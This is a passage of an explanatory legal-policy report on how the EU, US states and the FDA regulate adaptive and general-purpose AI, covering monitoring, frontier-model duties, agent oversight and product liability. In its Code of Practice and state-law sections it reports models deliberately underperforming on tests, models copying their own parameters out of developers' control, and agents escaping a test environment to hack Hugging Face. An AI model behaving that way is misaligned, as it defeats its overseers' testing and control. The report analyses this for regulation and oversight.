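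Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. Inconsistent FDA records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the FDA's database did not match its summary of the device for nine of them.

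The same review scored the public summary of each plan from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. None of the summaries mentioned continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that reads the public summary can learn only which changes the manufacturer may make, not what would prompt them.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

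Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer continues to use it. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The exemption doesn't mention locked systems, but planned retraining of a locked system should have the same status, since the definition covers only unplanned changes. For the loan model, the results would probably be:

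| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Yearly refit on recent loans, described in the documentation and tested as planned | No |
| Unplanned refit after a rise in interest rates | Only if it affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate for one group |
| Unplanned use of applicants' phone location as a new input | Probably, because it raises new questions about data and bias |
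| Use for farm mortgages | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

Whoever substantially modifies an AI system becomes its provider. A bank that adds phone location as an input to a model it bought would therefore take over the vendor's duties for its own version, including the conformity assessment.

The exemption resembles the American plan, but the check on it can be much weaker. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a credit scorer carries out its own assessment, so it both writes and approves the list of permitted changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the list must be. A provider could write that it will "retrain the model when performance declines" and then argue that it had planned every later retraining. An authority should reject such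 a vague entry, because nobody can assess a change in advance without knowing the data, the limits and the tests. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how much detail is enough.

### Feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

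Suppose the loan model estimates that 10% of applicants who moved house last year will default, when the true figure is 6%. If the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%, it will refuse all of them. None of them will appear in the next year's repayment data, so refitting the model every night would never correct the mistake. The lender could discover the mistake by approving 1,000 of these applicants at random. If 60 of them defaulted, it could be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 8%.

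A correct warning from a medical model can later look like a mistake. If an alarm prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record makes the alarm look false. A model that learns from such records may stop warning about the signs that prompted the correct alarm. To prevent this, developers have to record the treatment as well as the outcome.

### Systems already on the market

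Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the initial conformity assessment, so this test is hard to apply to an exempt system, which has never had one. A lender that refits an old model every year could argue that the design is the same and only the parameter values have changed. An authority could reply that in a learned system those values determine the behaviour. The lender's argument seems stronger for a routine refit with the same inputs than for a switch from regression to boosted trees.

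The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave unfair models alone, because improving one may mean losing the exemption and having to meet all the Act's requirements.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers changes after approval under the term "self-evolving behaviour". If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. The controls must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. For example, a factory robot could learn faster ways to stack boxes but not a shortcut through the area where people walk.

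A limit on what a robot may do is easier to check than a model's accuracy, because a fence or a simple written rule can enforce it whatever the robot learns. Such a limit is less useful for a credit scorer, whose harmful outputs look just like its good ones.

Since machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's rules on substantial modification, monitoring and incident reports don't apply directly to machines. The EU law that made this change also amended the Machinery Regulation. That regulation's term "self-evolving" fits adaptive systems better than locked ones, so it is less clear how the regulation treats a model that learned only before sale.

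### How developers detect drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The quickest way to look for it is to compare recent inputs with the training data. Lenders often use the population stability index, which divides a variable into bands and adds up

(recent share − original share) × ln(recent share / original share).

Suppose 50% of past borrowers had a debt ratio below 20%, 30% had a ratio from 20% to 40%, and 20% had a ratio above 40%. Among this year's applicants, the shares are 35%, 33% and 32%. The population stability index is 0.054 + 0.003 + 0.056, or about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so this result deserves a closer look.

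The index can raise a false alarm when the model still handles the new applicants well. It can also miss a serious problem, such as a rise in interest rates that makes the same kinds of borrower default more often. Lenders can detect either error only from loan outcomes, which may take a year to arrive.

There can also be too few outcomes to reliably detect a decline in performance. Suppose a clinic that uses the mole software sees ten melanomas a month, and sensitivity falls from 94% to 84%. The clinic raises an alarm if the software misses at least five of 30 melanomas in three months. That rule would cause a false alarm only about 3% of the time, but it would detect the fall only 54% of the time. It also assumes that the clinic eventually learns about every melanoma the software missed. A provider that combines the results of ten clinics would easily detect the fall, because it would expect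 about 48 misses in the same period instead of 18.

The conditions in which a model is used can change suddenly. American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% when the pandemic began. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021).

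Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Even so, hospitals could see from the number of alerts that something had changed long before anyone could measure the alerts' accuracy, because counting alerts requires no diagnosis and can be done the same day.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of these came within a year of authorisation. Recalls this early more likely reflect faults that testing missed than drift caused by gradual changes in patients, so monitoring matters most when a product is new.

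### Monitoring plans and incident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Deployers supply some of this data. If logs record the model's version, the provider can distinguish drift from the effects of an update. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

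The Act sets no minimum frequency for checks and no level of drift at which the provider must act. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for credit scorers begin. The FDA is also late. Its 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, but the agency still only aims to finish that guidance in the coming year (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

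Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

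| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is especially important for learned systems, because retraining could overwrite the only copy of the model that made the mistake. For medical devices, Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device law covers the other reports.

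These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than drift. If the loan model gradually refuses more people with foreign qualifications, no single refusal looks like an incident. The provider may discover the pattern only when it compares a year's results by group, and the 15 days start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the pattern. A provider that never makes the comparison may have nothing to report under Article 73, though it would probably be in breach of Article 72. To find such cases, an authority should ask for the monitoring results even when a provider has reported no incidents.

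## General-purpose models and open-ended outputs

Most of the duties described so far depend on an intended purpose. Users may ask a general-purpose AI model to draft a letter to a landlord, repair a program or explain a blood test, and the provider may not have declared any of these as an intended purpose. Without one, a tester can't draw up a complete list of tests, and "accuracy" has no single meaning. The provider also has no record of right answers to monitor the model against, unlike a lender, which eventually learns who repaid their loans.

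Nobody can list a general-purpose model's outputs in advance either. The loan model produces one number, but a language model that builds text from 100,000 possible words and word fragments can produce 10^500 different replies that are only 100 words or fragments long, and many letters to the landlord would be equally good. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore tried other approaches, such as requiring developers to look for a few very serious dangers, banning particular outputs, and examining a system's general abilities.

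### Duties for the model itself

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

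Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and tampering.

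None of these articles sets a minimum level of accuracy. A chatbot that gives wrong tax advice one time in twenty could comply with Article 55, because that article covers large-scale harm rather than everyday mistakes.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the European Union's Omnibus, it also has exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises and order the company to give it access to those systems.

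### From risk to release under the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to Article 55. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must approve this framework at least two weeks before release, and then work through four steps.

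In the identification step, the company lists the systemic risks the model could create. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's network.

**Analysis.** The company studies information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past attacks on hospitals. It tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Some tests must be open-ended and look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". These tests partly address the problem of abilities that nobody specified, because testers explore without a fixed list. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

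**Acceptance.** The company divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. It also adds a safety margin because tests may not reveal everything the model can do, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards.

The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the process from risk identification.

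Suppose the company decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier if it can break into 20% of realistic test networks by itself, and sets its own limit at 10% as a safety margin. The model breaks into three of 50 networks, or 6%, but with so few tests, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is almost 15%, well above the company's limit. A careful company would run more tests or release the model only to vetted users at first. Some models can recognise a test and may deliberately underperform in it, so a low break-in rate is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

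The company in this example chose the tier, the margin and the number of tests itself, much as the provider of a CV sorter chooses its own error rate under Article 9. But the Code makes these choices easier to check. By the time of release, the company must give the AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely only on scores. For its most capable models, the company generally must update the report every six months.

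Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The deadlines for reporting incidents match those in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Such breaches include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

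The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity, although a provider can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

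### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, though National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

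Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins, they must also publish reports on each new model's abilities, intended uses, risk assessments and outside evaluations, and send the state government summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, according to McGuireWoods (2025), but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

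New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
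| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027, under the version agreed at signing |

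For a company with yearly revenue of €30 billion, the maximum European penalty would be €900 million, while the maximum Californian penalty for one violation would be less than twenty minutes of that revenue.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's position is consistent with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, bodily injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, a signatory would probably have had to report such an attack within five days.

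Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader bill he vetoed in 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law.

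The gap matters because SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about risks to inform future laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on companies having to report the events legislators would learn the most from, which seem to include an attack in which a model escapes and nobody gets hurt.

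Federal law could still displace the state laws. Tjan notes in *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* that SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the same questions. No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December.

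### When a possible output makes a system illegal

The duties on frontier models concern broad dangers, but the AI Act also bans some systems because of particular outputs. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

A system made for this purpose is illegal. A general image generator is illegal to sell or put into service only if it meets both of these conditions:

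- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. An accidental output doesn't count against them.

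The word "reproducible" is hard to apply to a generator that starts each image from random numbers. Suppose its safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 attempts to obtain a banned image. A person who tries once will almost certainly fail, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 3,000 attempts the chance is 95%. If users make a million attempts in a month, the system will produce about 1,000 banned images.

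The Act doesn't define "reproducible". A sensible reading is that an outcome is reproducible if a determined user could obtain it again with ordinary effort. If the same request had to give the same result every time, almost every image generator would fall outside the ban, which can't be what legislators wanted. Almost no general image generator would be legal without perfect safeguards if two banned images anywhere were enough.

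On that reading, controls around the model matter as much as the model. If the provider blocks an account after five attempts, the user's chance of success falls to 0.5%, although the model's failure rate is still one in 1,000. The provider would also have to make it hard to open new accounts. Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists such controls, including usage restrictions and abuse detection, as well as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs.

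The same recital treats safeguards as adequate under the second condition if they follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This is weaker than Article 5, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. The article takes precedence over the recital, so a large reduction may not be enough. But no learned filter can guarantee that a banned image will never appear, and a court that demanded a guarantee would in effect ban general image generators.

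Neither text gives a maximum failure rate. "Demonstrably" suggests that the provider needs test results, and by the 3/*n* rule it would take 3,000 attempts, all blocked, to show a rate of at most 0.1%. That result would apply only to the kinds of attempt the testers thought of. Tests involving child abuse material are also difficult because producing it can be a crime. Recital 13 permits legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so how thoroughly a provider can test may depend on the country.

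Downloadable models are harder to judge. The provider can't block accounts, and a user may be able to switch off a separate filter by deleting one line of code. That is hardly a significant modification, though retraining the model on thousands of new images probably is. The recital says that corrective measures must be reasonable for how the provider released the system, but it doesn't settle how much protection a downloadable model needs in the first place. A provider that misjudges this could face a large fine, since breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

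### Examining medical AI like a doctor

A ban works for outputs that are unacceptable whoever receives them. Most medical advice is good or bad depending on the patient, so the FDA is considering another approach for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy.

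The FDA accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive. Doctors aren't tested on every case they might see either, so medical training relies on exams, supervised practice and later checks. The FDA calls its equivalent a competency-based approach.

How much evidence a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the agency's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low on both scales. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk even though the device only gives information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't change that. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor is less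 risky than starting treatment for a stroke without one.

The device would first undergo a set of non-clinical tests. The FDA suggests ten subjects for these, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, expressing uncertainty and performing equally well for people with different accents. Testers would repeat and rephrase questions to see whether the answers stay consistent. They would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. A device would score lower if it missed emergencies or sent every patient to hospital.

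Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods:

- running the device on existing patient data
- running it alongside normal care while hiding its output from staff
- having it deal with actors trained to play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

When a question has no single right answer, the benchmark could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

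The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a language model's skills may not go together as human skills tend to. An exam is evidence of how a doctor will handle other cases because a doctor who can work out a difficult dose can nearly always work out an easy one. A language model may get the difficult dose right but fail when the patient describes the same problem in different words. The tests of rephrased questions check for this directly, but they can cover only a sample of the possible wordings.

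The FDA had received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports considering both independence and consequences but wants clear criteria for placing a device on each scale. It argues that without them, two manufacturers could describe similar devices differently, and a small difference in description could lead to a much heavier burden. It also objects to treating a device as riskier just because patients use it themselves.

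The Chamber mainly objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have the FDA test each task in the device's intended use. This would give clearer results for a device that only adjusts insulin doses. But for a device that answers any medical question, someone would first have to list the tasks, which is the problem that led the FDA to consider competency.

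Another disputed question, raised by the FDA, is whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because studies before approval are expensive and cover only one version of a device, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the change because its clients would save money, but its point about versions is sound. The maker of the underlying model may change it without the device manufacturer asking, and the manufacturer can't easily specify another company's update in a change control plan.

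If evidence about a device is gathered only after release, patients encounter its errors first. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. A test on 3,000 representative cases would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem before release. If the manufacturer relied on monitoring instead and the device held 50,000 conversations in its first month, about 50 patients would receive dangerous advice that month. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for tests of rare or minor errors than for tests of common, serious ones. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that some monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

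### Who oversees an agent

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, often using other software. If each step is correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need 50 minutes, which might be longer than the task would take by hand.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people ("natural persons" in Article 14), and the deployer has to appoint them. A second AI program can therefore monitor an agent and raise alerts, but it can't replace the human overseer. In its paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring of medical devices. Many agents are not high-risk, and the Act doesn't require an overseer for those. Someone who uses an agent to book a holiday isn't a deployer, because the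 definition excludes personal use.

The FDA's proposed tests for agents include checks that they stay within safe limits, detect tool failures, and stop for human approval before irreversible actions. Suppose a clinic's agent renews prescriptions by reading the patient's record, checking for dangerous drug combinations, drafting an order, and sending it to a pharmacy. A doctor who must approve the order before the agent sends it can catch an absurd dose. But if the agent opened the wrong patient's record, the order may still look sensible, and the doctor can catch the mistake only if the screen shows which record the agent used.

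The person who sets an agent's permissions may have more control over it than the person who approves its orders. A clinic manager who lets the agent renew blood pressure tablets but never opioids rules out a whole class of errors before the agent starts. The doctor who approves the orders can oversee the agent's work only within those permissions, so a clinic that names the doctor as overseer should also record who set them.

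## Liability for behaviour nobody foresaw

If a clinic records who set an agent's permissions, it knows whose decision let the agent act, but a patient harmed by the agent still needs legal grounds for compensation. In negligence, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. In strict product liability, the manufacturer's care doesn't matter, but the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

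### Why learned behaviour strains both

If a programmer confuses two units of measurement and an insulin pump delivers ten times the right dose, a court will probably find negligence, because any competent company would have tested for this. A learned model might instead give too much insulin only when a patient has exercised in the evening and wears a new type of sensor. The fact that nobody foresaw that combination needn't defeat the claim, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and every pump maker knows that overdoses can happen. It is harder to say what the developer should have done differently. If it tested as thoroughly as any reasonable company would, it was not negligent, and the patient cannot recover damages for negligence.

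Strict liability avoids that problem but requires a defect. In rule-based software, a defect is usually a departure from what its programmers intended. A learned model can harm someone while performing as it did in testing. The mole software described earlier finds 94% of melanomas. A patient whose melanoma it misses can argue that the product failed, and the manufacturer can reply that it performed as promised.

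### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old law covered products sold before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

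Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose has merely supplied information. The recital's examples of information are media files and e-books, but an answer composed for one patient seems closer to the behaviour of software.

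A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after sale. The European Union states in recital 32 that a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that nobody predicted the error. Warnings don't make a defective product safe either, so the mole software's maker can't rely only on the 94% figure in its instructions. However, a court could still decide that the public isn't entitled to expect more than 94%.

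A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. This defence doesn't apply if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The same exception covers defects that arise when a model changes by learning. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

The state-of-the-art defence remains. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just to the company, could not have revealed the defect. Tests can reveal defects in a learned system even if, as its maker may argue, nobody could find them by reading a million parameters. If the pump gives an overdose on one in 1,000 nights that combine evening exercise and the new sensor, 3,000 simulated nights of that kind would probably reveal the defect. To use the defence, the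 manufacturer would have to prove that nobody could have known to test that combination. The defence seems more plausible for, say, a type of cyberattack that no researcher had yet described.

### An overdose after an update

Suppose a patient buys an insulin pump in March 2027. A year later, the manufacturer installs a retrained model over the internet. Two months later, the pump gives her too much insulin after an evening run. She collapses, breaks a hip and loses €9,000 in wages.

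She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The damage is easy to prove, since the directive covers personal injury and the resulting loss of income. To prove the defect and the causal link, she needs the manufacturer's records. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her hospital file and the glucose readings on her phone, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the dose log, the test results for both versions and reports from other patients. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in an understandable form.

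The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of four situations:

| Reason for the presumption | How it could arise here |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds the dose log |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump lacks a logging function that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The pump gave ten times the usual dose |
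| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | The dose was 30% too high, for reasons hidden in the parameters |

The last of these matters most for learned systems. The European Union lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity in recital 48, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the model works or why it makes proof difficult. She only has to show that a defect is likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. The court can presume the causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

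Suppose the records show that severe low blood sugar followed evening exercise on 6 of every 10,000 such nights before the update and on 18 afterwards. If nothing else changed, 12 of those 18 cases would not have happened with the old model, so the chance that the update caused her episode is about two in three. If the rate had risen only to 9, the chance would be one in three, and she would need other evidence. An expert could run her readings through both versions, but only if the company kept the readings and both versions. If the old model would have given a safe dose, that would be stronger evidence than the statistics.

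The manufacturer can't argue that the pump was safe when the patient bought it, because the manufacturer controlled the update. If she ignored a loud alarm, the court may reduce her compensation. If a nurse contributed to the overdose by entering the wrong weight, the manufacturer still owes her the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. If another company supplied the defective model, she can claim from either company.

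Victims normally have to sue within ten years of the product's release. A substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, starts a new ten-year period.

### Late and uneven national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve countries had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

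The delay matters to victims because a directive can't normally impose duties on a private company until it is written into national law. Courts in countries that missed the deadline must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for its delay.

The national laws will also differ. Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-the-art defence, which the directive allows, while Germany keeps it for software. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, although the directive doesn't expressly let countries change that test.

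The directive moves some of the risk of missing evidence onto the manufacturer. English criminal courts did nearly the opposite in the Horizon scandal.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs made the system report shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls.

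Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that defendants could have used to rebut this presumption, and some defendants who asked for the records didn't get them.

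In 2019, in a case brought by 555 branch managers against the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in its Horizon accounting software could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions linked to Horizon by statute in May 2024. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

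Horizon was conventional software whose code an expert could have read, but this did not help defendants who had no access to it. Readable code makes errors easier to prove only if the accused can have an expert examine it, along with the records of known faults.

The presumption suits a learned system even less. An accounting program that adds up a day's sales has one right answer, so it at least makes sense to presume that it worked. A learned model can work exactly as designed and still be wrong. Suppose the Post Office used a model to detect theft in 10,000 branches, 20 of which were run by thieves. A model that flagged 95% of the thieves and 1% of the honest managers would flag 19 thieves and about 100 honest people. Roughly 84% of the people flagged would be innocent, although nothing had malfunctioned.

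A court might still presume that the written code around a model correctly recorded the time or the model's version, but it should be cautious even about that after the Post Office Horizon scandal. Anyone who wants to use a model's output against a defendant should have to produce the inputs, the model's version and its error rate on similar cases.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

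The car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee of them or use its emergency brakes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. McGee often got it back by stopping, shifting into park and driving on. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane road.

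In August 2025 a jury found that the Autopilot defect and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and $200 million in punitive damages.

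Under the new European directive, McGee, the driver, would be a third party. A manufacturer in Tesla's position would therefore owe the victims their full compensation, about $129 million on the jury's figures, and would have to recover McGee's share from him itself. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

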